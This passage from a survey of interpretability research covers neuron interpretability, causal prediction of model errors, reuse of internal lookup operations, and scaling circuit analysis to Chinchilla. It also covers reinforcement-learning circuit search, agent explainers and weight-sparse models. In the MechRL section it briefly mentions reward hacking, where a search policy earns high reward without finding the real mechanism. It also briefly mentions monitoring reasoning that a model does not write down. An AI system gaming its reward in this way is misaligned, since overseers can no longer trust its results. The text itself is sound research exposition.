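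The researchers also used the extended method to study how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and another when they did not. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. The same heads seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23.

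The method explains individual attention scores better than the final attention pattern, which depends on how the scores for all positions compare. Error terms also remain a problem. For a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found features that marked the correct option and influenced Haiku's answer, but error terms obscured how Haiku computed which option was correct.

### The return to neurons

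Several studies in 2026 reopened the question of whether neurons are interpretable. If they were, researchers could trace circuits without a replacement model and the errors it introduces. The benchmark results for Llama and Gemma had already given a reason to ask, since plain neurons isolated variables better than sparse-autoencoder features did.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, at the MLP block's output, which already mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring each neuron's own activation instead made circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. Using RelP to score neurons, they found that about 200 gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable with sparse-autoencoder features.

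They also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as finding a city's state, and changing their activity changed the answer. This makes it less likely that two-step recall is an artefact of transcoders, but it doesn't test whether the features found in Haiku were the right units for that model.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further and disputes that superposition explains most polysemantic neurons. Cammarata argues that a neuron usually starts with one job and acquires related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The texts that activate such a neuron can look random to someone who doesn't know how it developed.

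Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. Studies in 2023 gave far lower estimates, and one found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

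In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found that neurons look simpler when one examines both what activates them and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They still usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so interpretable neurons do not imply that each fact has a single location.

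### How many neurons does a model need?

A person can study 200 neurons, but it matters what behaviour those neurons are used to explain. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested predictions on text in general in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

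The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy, though the comparison was with random text, which made the test easy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron's strong activations and replaced them with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Some neurons remained polysemantic.

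inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models in each family needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's 7.8% also leaves out an expert that is always active. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept to about 18%.

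These results are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits. Arora and colleagues held all the other neurons at their average activations and measured only the difference between singular and plural verbs, while inneratom-ai required the model to keep predicting every kind of token almost as well as before. A neuron can be easy to describe even if the model uses a few hundred thousand others at the same time. But someone who wants to explain a whole prediction, and doesn't know in advance which contrast to study, still has far too many neurons to inspect.

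Transcoders reduce that number but lose some accuracy. Haiku's had about 235 active features per token and left 21.7% of the MLP output unexplained. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared features with neurons after setting weak neuron activations to zero. Features did substantially better on reconstruction, sparsity and automated measures of interpretability. However, those automated measures rely largely on what activates a unit, which can make a neuron look less coherent than its effect on the model, as with Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron.

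The best unit may depend on the part of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress many concepts into the residual stream but not into the neurons of their MLP blocks, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, researchers could use neurons to trace computation within MLP blocks, but would still need learned features for the residual stream, including what attention heads read from it.

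It may also depend on the purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, is no longer to decompose models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety work within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

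## Record lookup in Qwen, Gemma and Llama: validation by prediction and reuse

Researchers who have found the mechanism behind a behaviour should be able to do something new with it, such as predicting when the model will fail on unfamiliar prompts or running one step of the computation in a different task. Both are harder than reproducing the original behaviour.

### Predicting wrong answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers would be correct. They assumed that a model that reliably does a task computes certain intermediate values, and that an answer reached without them is more likely to be wrong.

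They used five tasks: indirect-object identification, price comparison, naming a city's country, multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to hide all knowledge of Harry Potter. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier work and located its variables with DAS, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter to the algorithm but lowered the model's accuracy, such as writing pounds instead of dollars.

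Their first method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses interchange interventions to score each answer. For the indirect-object task, it works roughly as follows.

1. Run the model on the new prompt. Suppose it answers with the second of the two names.
2. Copy the variable for the name's position into a run on a familiar prompt, one where the right answer is the first name.
3. Check whether the model now gives the second name there too.
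4. Repeat with other familiar prompts and average the results.

If the variable determined the original answer, the copy should usually change the answer on the familiar prompts. The second method, *value probing*, trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the same subspace and uses the classifier's confidence as the score, without any swaps.

The researchers compared these methods with the model's own confidence in its output and with an ordinary probe trained on the last prompt token to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC for this distinction on one altered version of each task. Where a method has several versions, the table gives the best score.

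| Change to the prompt | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in pounds | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Example cities all in Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Misleading extra option in exam questions | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

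Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 altered tasks, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. It had no such lead on the original prompts, where the ordinary probe scored 0.96 on prices and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. The probe's score fell to 0.63 when the currency changed. Many internal signals predict correctness on the prompts used to find them, but far fewer still do when the prompts change.

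The near-perfect score with Chinese names may be less impressive than it looks. Huang and colleagues allow the expected position to come from either the model's answer or the prompt. In this task, the prompt determines the right answer, so taking the position from the prompt would give the method that answer.

### When prediction and control come apart

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested both methods on code. They asked two models whether the models' own programs were correct, then tried to predict which verdicts to trust. When the programming language changed, value probing scored 0.73 in Qwen3-Coder-30B, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe and 0.64 for confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, neither causal method significantly outperformed the best alternative. No method worked reliably on a different set of programming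 problems.

They also found that a subspace can control an answer without predicting whether the answer is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict 91–95% of the time, but value probing in those layers predicted correctness no better than it did with random subspaces. This can happen because the state that makes the model say "yes" may look the same whether "yes" is right or wrong.

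An internal signal can also predict a behavior without helping to produce it, so successful prediction doesn't show that the signal is part of the mechanism. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules: the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or the brackets are properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule, and the training data included no strings like it. Certain attention patterns on the training data predicted which models would follow the nesting rule on such strings. But when the researchers made attention uniform, models with one of these patterns followed the nesting rule more often, so the pattern had been working against the rule it predicted.

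Researchers are now trying prediction on harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announced a competition to predict whether models that solve olympiad mathematics problems will also solve altered versions of them. Two early baselines were right 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A lookup in two steps

Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, tested whether parts of a computation can be reused. Their prompts contain a table of records about people and ask for one field, such as the first person's job. They proposed that the model answers in two steps:

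SELECT: table, "first" or "last" → reference to a record

LOAD: table, reference, field → value

Researchers tested whether a model keeps the choice of record separate from the choice of field. They took its internal states for all eight combinations of two record choices and four fields, removed the labels, and tried all 840 ways of arranging the states in a two-by-four grid. For each arrangement, they approximated every state as an average plus one vector for its row and another for its column. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best arrangement left 3.5% of the variation unexplained, and the next best left 16.5%. The best arrangement matched the true labels in all eight cells.

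This shows that the states have the right structure, but not how the model uses them. To find out, Chen and colleagues moved the state after SELECT from one run (the donor) to another (the recipient). In their example, the donor prompt asks for Alice's job, which is "doctor". The recipient prompt asks for Bob's city and has a different table, in which Alice is a lawyer who lives in Lima.

| Recipient's answer after the transplant | What the transplanted state would have supplied |
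|---|---|
| Doctor | The value from the donor's table |
| Lawyer | The choice of Alice and the choice of "job" |
| Lima | The choice of Alice only |
| Bob's city | Nothing that changed the answer |

The answer was "Lima", which wasn't the donor's answer, so the transplant can't have copied it. The recipient used the transplanted state to choose a record, then took the field and value from its own prompt. This kind of result occurred in 100% of cases in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and in 83.3% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B. The donor's field never carried over in any model.

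The reference contains something more specific than a name such as "Alice". The researchers tested this with tables in which two people had the same name. Installing a reference picked out the intended person 91.2% of the time in Qwen and 96.3% in Gemma, while giving the name alone worked about half the time.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had separated a reference from a value in a similar way in Gemma-2 2B. They transplanted a state from a prompt whose answer was "cod" into a prompt that didn't contain the word. When they did this at one layer, the model didn't answer "cod", as would happen if the state was a reference with nothing to refer to. When they did it one layer later, the model answered "cod", because by then the state held the answer itself.

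### Identifying an operation by what it does

A lookup may use different attention heads in different models, or on different prompts in the same model. Chen and colleagues therefore identify an operation by how it changes a state, regardless of where the change occurs. They first tested this on transformers compiled with Tracr, where the right answer is known.

The researchers' compiled models contained 12 occurrences of six rules for rearranging a sequence, such as reversing it. For each pair of occurrences, they fitted one linear map to both and a separate map to each. They counted the two as the same operation if the shared map predicted new states as well as the separate maps did. This method was right for all 66 pairs, while judging by shared attention heads was right for only 33.

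The next experiment tested composition with rotations and reflections of a square. The method learned each operation separately, predicted the state after the first and used that prediction as the input to the second. The predictions and the model's resulting behaviour were correct in all 80 cases. Reversing the order gave the wrong result for all six pairs of operations where order matters and the right result for all four where it doesn't.

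In the equivalent test on the pretrained models, LOAD receives a reference predicted by the fitted version of SELECT instead of the model's own. Chen and colleagues rescale the success rate as they do the recovery score and call the result the efficacy. A baseline that leaves out the contribution being tested counts as 0, and a comparison case that normally uses the model's own state counts as 1.

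| Model and type of value | Baseline | Composed operations | Reference | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, numbers | 94.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Qwen, categories | 67.5% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.74 |
| Gemma, categories | 17.5% | 89.0% | 100% | 0.87 |
| Llama, categories | 0% | 59.8% | 95.1% | 0.63 |

The efficacy of 0.82 for numbers in Qwen comes from a gain of only 4.5 percentage points. Gemma's result is stronger evidence because its baseline was low.

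The researchers also reconstructed a reference in one context and installed it in another, where the model had to use it with different records. This worked every time in Qwen, 95% of the time in Gemma and 60% in Llama. Incorrect references and random replacements never produced the right answer in Qwen and did so at most 5% of the time in Llama. In Gemma, however, random replacements produced the right answer 31% of the time.

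### Linking operations from separate tasks

Chen and colleagues then found LOAD, ADD and COMPARE on three separate tasks in Qwen and Gemma and tried to connect the three operations. Copying the output state of one operation directly into the next failed every time, possibly because the two operations represent the same number differently.

They solved this with two translations for each connection. The first converts an operation's output into a common format, and the second converts that format into the state the next operation needs. They fitted each translation only on its own operation's task, never on a pair of connected operations, and made no further adjustments for the new tasks.

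The longest of the main tests was a sensor task in which the chain had to look up a station's reading, add a correction, and classify the result as above, below or equal to a threshold. Overall accuracy in Qwen was 81%, compared with 90% when the researchers gave COMPARE the model's own state for the correct input.

| Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Linked chain | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| COMPARE with the model's own state | 90.0% | 80.0% |
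| Best control (no change, untranslated state or random replacement) | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Model answers directly | 33.3% | 32.0% |
| Model writes out its reasoning | 100% | 100% |

Qwen's chain was right on every question where the result was above or below the threshold, but on only 42% of those where the two were equal. An addition error of 1 often leaves "above" correct but always makes "equal" wrong, which may explain part of the gap. It can't explain the whole gap, because COMPARE scored only 70% on the equal cases even with the model's own state.

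The chain might have reached its answers without using every step. To test this, the researchers redirected LOAD to a different station. Qwen's answer matched the new station's reading 99.3% of the time. The researchers also selected 143 cases where the new answer differed from both the original answer and the answer the chain would give without the addition. The chain gave the new answer in all 143. This is better evidence of linking than the 81% score because it shows that the chain used both the particular reading it retrieved and the correction.

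Linking is meant to test whether one operation can use another's internal result, and it has little value as a way to get answers. On two of the three shorter tasks, Qwen did better when it answered directly than when the operations were linked. In chains of ten linked operations, accuracy on above-or-below questions fell to 84.7%, but it stayed above 99% when intermediate results were passed as text.

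### Does the model use the state itself?

Reuse shows that a model *can* compute with a state that researchers install, but on ordinary prompts it may compute the answer another way, perhaps from a second copy of the same information. *Native mediation* means that the model's computation on ordinary prompts passes through the state.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference with two compiled transformers that behave identically. Both contain an intermediate state and an exact copy of it, but later layers read the original in the first transformer and the copy in the second. Changing the original produced the intended new result in 64 of 64 cases in the first and 0 of 64 in the second.

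The correct route in a pretrained model isn't known, so the researchers ran two complementary swaps between pairs of prompts that differed in one place and had different answers. The first swapped only the small subspace they had found, and the second swapped everything except that subspace. For LOAD, ADD and COMPARE in Qwen and Gemma, the first swap changed the answer to the other prompt's 89–99% of the time, and the second did so at most 0.6% of the time. If the model had relied on another copy of the information in the remaining activations, the second swap should have changed the answer more often.

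These swaps don't rule out a dormant pathway. In the three-value network described earlier, where the output is twice the second hidden value plus the third, swapping only the misleading direction changed the output from 1 to 5. Swapping everything except that direction makes the hidden values 3, −2 and 5, so the output stays at 2 × (−2) + 5 = 1. The misleading direction therefore passes both parts of the test. Tanyel and Ayvaz's result implies that if the first swap produces the whole effect, the second must produce almost none of it.

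That result is approximate, and Qwen and Gemma may not have used a dormant pathway. But the low figure for the second swap is not fully independent evidence. Clamping later neurons to their normal ranges, as Liu and Chen did, would be a useful additional check.

In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether several later operations draw on one shared internal state. They checked their method on 16 small networks built with known structures. It classified 14 correctly, but it reported a shared state in one of the 12 networks that had none, a false-positive rate of 8.3%, above their limit of 5%.

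### How far the structured prompts limit the result

Chen and colleagues studied only a few operations, on prompts with a regular format. In another experiment, Qwen chose the right sequence of operations for all 400 sensor questions, but an outside program placed the inputs and ran each operation separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Qwen runs the whole sequence internally when it answers a question.

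The lookup task also covered only the first and last records, which may be the easiest cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 groups of associated words, such as people and what they love. As with the earlier list of ten people, Gemma-2 2B looked up groups by position mainly at the ends of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour, and the model relied more on the word in the question or on a direct reference to the answer. The researchers found a similar mixture in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

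A description that combined all three mechanisms scored 0.95 for similarity to Gemma's predictions, where 1 means identical. A description that used only position scored 0.44, lower than one that treated every group as equally likely. A version of SELECT fitted to the first and last records may therefore fail on the ones in between.

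## Multiple choice in Chinchilla 70B: what limits scaling

By 2023, researchers had traced circuits mainly in small models such as GPT-2 small, and it was unclear whether their methods would work on much larger ones. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried them on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

The researchers chose a behaviour that smaller models lacked. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four answers labelled A to D, Chinchilla picked the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The smaller model did slightly better (32%) when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. It also failed on questions that required no knowledge, such as which option matches a given word. It seemed unable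 to find the letter that labelled an answer, so the researchers studied only that step in the larger model.

### From the answer to its letter

Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the researchers could calculate each component's direct effect from ordinary runs, without patching. They took the amount a component added to the correct letter's logit and subtracted the average amount it added to all four letters' logits. 45 components (32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

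Lieberum and colleagues then ran Chinchilla on one question while replacing the activations of all 45 components with those from a question with a different answer. This recovered most of the model's performance on the second question. These components come late in the model, so their activations already include the results of earlier components, and the researchers describe them as the end of the circuit.

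When the researchers patched the components one at a time, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, for which they had no satisfying explanation. Head 24.18 had an unusually large total effect because other heads depended on it.

The researchers inferred a partial route from the attention patterns. Heads such as 24.18 attend to the text of the correct answer and pass information to what they called Correct Letter heads, which attend to the matching letter and raise its logit. Other heads attend to all four letters about equally, or always to the same one.

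### What the Correct Letter heads look for

The researchers compressed the queries and keys of the Correct Letter heads to three dimensions without harming performance on MMLU. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D were at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner for the right answer. Perhaps the corners represented "first item", "second item" and so on, in which case different labels should work equally well.

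| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | The compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla did the task badly, and these heads seemed not to contribute |

With random letters, the keys pointed in roughly the same directions but were shorter. The heads apparently use both a general signal for position in a list and something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe the heads, with variables such as "item number", but warned that those names were only approximately right. They found the important components in a 70-billion-parameter model but only partly explained what those components represented.

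### Counting connections and runs

Lieberum and colleagues didn't test every connection between components, and a count shows why. Suppose a model has L layers with H heads each. A head in layer ℓ, counting from zero, can read from the embeddings and from the H heads and one MLP block in every earlier layer. It does so through three inputs (query, key and value). An MLP block has one input and can also read from the heads in its own layer. Adding up over all layers:

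connections into heads = 3H × sum of (1 + (H + 1)ℓ)

connections into MLP blocks = sum of (1 + H + (H + 1)ℓ)

connections into the output = 1 + (H + 1)L

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Counting the connections into the heads' query, key and value inputs, into the MLPs, and into the output gives 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, and the same count gives 39,452,160 + 210,600 + 5,201 = 39,667,961. Chinchilla has about 36 times as many heads but more than 1,200 times as many connections, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of heads.

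Each run also takes about 600 times as much compute on Chinchilla as on GPT-2 small, if compute is proportional to the number of parameters. The last column multiplies the growth in runs by 600.

| Measurement | Runs, GPT-2 small | Runs, Chinchilla | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate every connection from a gradient | 3 | 3 | 600× |
| Patch each component | 156 | 5,200 | 20,000× |
| Patch each pair of components | 12,090 | 13,517,400 | 670,000× |
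| Test each connection | 32,491 | 39,667,961 | 730,000× |

At an assumed one second per run, patching every component of Chinchilla would take about 87 minutes, and testing every connection would take 459 days. Gradient approximations avoid this growth in the number of runs but can misjudge a connection. The time needed to patch pairs matters because patching one component at a time can miss interactions and backup components.

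Researchers also have to repeat this work for every behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) ran ACDC on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small, and each search took between 3,401 and 19,940 runs. For naming a country's capital, no setting produced a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9, and the highest was 0.72.

### Behaviours that don't come down to one token

Patching works best with two prompts that differ in one respect and an answer that is a single token. Even multiple-choice prompts needed adjusting to fit this format. Lieberum and colleagues ended each prompt with an opening bracket so that the answer letter would come next. For numbered answers, they had to reword the prompt and count several tokens, such as "1" and "one", as the same answer.

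Research in 2025 and 2026 still depended on this format. OpenAI's study of specially trained models, described below, used 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. Khadka excluded induction, one of the best-known behaviours in the field, because its circuit in GPT-2 small was so spread out that the search would have needed about 16,000 candidate connections.

Many behaviours that matter for safety don't fit the multiple-choice format. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published in December 2025, says that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. It lists sampling, multi-turn conversations and tool use among the obstacles to reverse-engineering a model.

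Patching is harder to apply to sampled text because each token the model generates becomes part of its input. If a patch changes the tenth word of an answer, everything after it may change too, so later positions in the two runs no longer correspond. A researcher then has no obvious place to take the next replacement activation from.

Written reasoning also moves part of the computation outside the network. In the sensor task in the previous section, Qwen did far better when it wrote out its reasoning. A circuit for one token can't explain that improvement, because each reasoning step uses the text of earlier steps.

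Analysis time also grows with the length of the text. If each token's attribution graph takes two hours to analyze, a 2,000-token answer would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Researchers could study only the most important tokens, but they would first need a way to identify them.

### The work of interpreting components

Lieberum and colleagues called their manual analysis very labour-intensive. Such analysis takes substantial work even when the network is designed to be easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

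Spending more time on a component doesn't always settle what it does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. Across 150 ordinary passages, it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. The label may fit the original task but not much of what the head does elsewhere.

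### How large a model each test has reached

These are the largest models in the main studies of each kind, although larger examples may exist.

| Test | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transplanting a state to see how a model looks up an item | Qwen | 72 billion |
| Patching a set of important components | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| Predicting whether answers are correct from a located variable | Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion |
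| Reusing an operation in a different task | Qwen2.5 | 14 billion |
| Keeping only an automatically found circuit | CodeLlama | 13 billion |
| Detecting planted pathways | Qwen2.5 | 7 billion |
| Comparing a found circuit with a known one | InterpBench transformers | Tiny (the largest task uses six layers) |
| Intervening on features from an attribution graph | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public |

Researchers have run tests involving a few chosen sites on the largest models. Tests that keep only a circuit are harder because researchers have to account for everything outside it. The Haiku result is hard to classify because the replacement model's errors compound over layers.

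### Learning how to search

In *MechRL*, Khadka tried to avoid starting each circuit search from scratch by using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program, called a policy, is a small network rather than a language model, and it learns to remove connections from GPT-2 small.

For each behaviour, EAP-IG first ranks all the connections, and the policy receives the top 3,000. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 of them, remove everything leaving one component, or stop. The reward is the change in

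w × (1 − k/K) − λ × max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of connections left, K is 3,000, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is the target. The weights w and λ determine how much a small circuit and a faithful one matter. If w is 1 and λ is 10 (invented values), removing 30 connections earns 0.01. But if that takes faithfulness from the target to 0.005 below it, the penalty is 0.05 and the net reward is −0.04.

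Khadka trained one policy on 12 variants of three tasks, including indirect objects and greater-than, then tested it on seven other behaviours. After brief extra training on each behaviour, the policy's circuits had 290 to 700 connections and a faithfulness of at least 0.89.

A policy can also earn a high reward without finding the real mechanism, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Khadka made three checks on the circuits found before the extra training:

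- They contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier studies had named, across the six behaviours with published circuits.
- Removing the circuit from the model brought faithfulness down to about zero.
- Random circuits of the same size also had a faithfulness of about zero.

These checks rule out a circuit that scores well only because of its size, but they are weaker evidence that the policy found the right mechanism. A circuit with 700 connections has more than four for each of GPT-2 small's 156 components, so it could include many of the named components by chance. The tests of hand-found circuits also showed that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

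The policy learned something beyond the ranking it started with. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuits were at least as faithful as circuits made of the same number of top-ranked connections. Between 30% and 50% of the connections it kept came from further down the ranking, and removing these lower-ranked connections usually reduced faithfulness.

The policy hasn't yet saved any computation. One search took about 2,500 runs, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training the policy took about 600,000, so it would have to search for roughly 100 behaviours to make up for its training. ACDC also found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours. The extra training took another 40,000 runs per behaviour, more than ACDC's whole search. Scaling is also a problem, because 3,000 candidates are 9% of the connections in GPT-2 small but less than 0.01% of those in Chinchilla.

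### Language models as explainers

Other researchers use language-model agents to interpret a circuit after a search has found it. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, the largest of which, in LLaMA-7B, had 64 heads. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts to test its ideas. It used these tools about 14 times per component.

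The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered once. Claude had also memorised at least one answer, since it could list the heads in the indirect-object circuit and their roles without running an experiment. To test how much memorisation mattered, the researchers mixed scrambled data into the tools' results. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the data was scrambled, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance, but it may have helped when less was scrambled.

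They therefore proposed a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' published groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and random ones scored −0.28 to −0.18. The groupings ranked as expected, but even the published ones scored low. Two heads can do the same job while reading from different directions in the residual stream, and swapping their weights would then break both.

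Circuits from InterpBench offer another way to avoid memorisation, since their mechanisms are known but not famous. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduces HyVE, an agent that observes a component, proposes a role and designs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again. On 84 circuits with about two components each, the best models chose the correct role from five options for 79% of components and described the overall task correctly 83% of the time. Their detailed descriptions of components scored at most 0.59 out of 1.

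The stronger models usually started with reasonable hypotheses but made mistakes when testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models write better code, so failed runs may already be less of a problem. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Claude explained eight of ten components correctly, which suggests that agents can help with models that weren't built for the purpose. Agents still need tests that can catch a plausible but wrong explanation.

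### Training models with simpler circuits

Gao and colleagues changed the model rather than the search method. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

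For each task, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping the error below a fixed limit, replacing each removed part's activation with its average. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another records its type. An attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies the type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

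Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should make mistakes on long nested lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. If a list has two open brackets in 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 and the model closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should close only one. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the researchers derived the failure from the mechanism before finding it in the complete model.

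*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models, which isn't true of ordinary models.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the frontier, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

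They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary, dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. These results show that the translated changes can influence the dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one.

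### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders look for simple parts in a model's activations. *Parameter decomposition* looks for them in the weights, so it can work on a model that someone has already trained. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

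For an input x, a piece produces (vᵀx)u, where v determines what the piece responds to and u determines what it writes. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share the same neurons.

The same matrix can be split into many different sets of pieces, so the researchers trained the pieces to meet two further conditions. As few pieces as possible should matter on any given input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. As with the InterpBench models, removing pieces in combination catches those that cancel each other out. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method, called VPD, tests random ones and also searches for those whose removal changes the output most.

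The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so a circuit made of whole heads would have mixed them together. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

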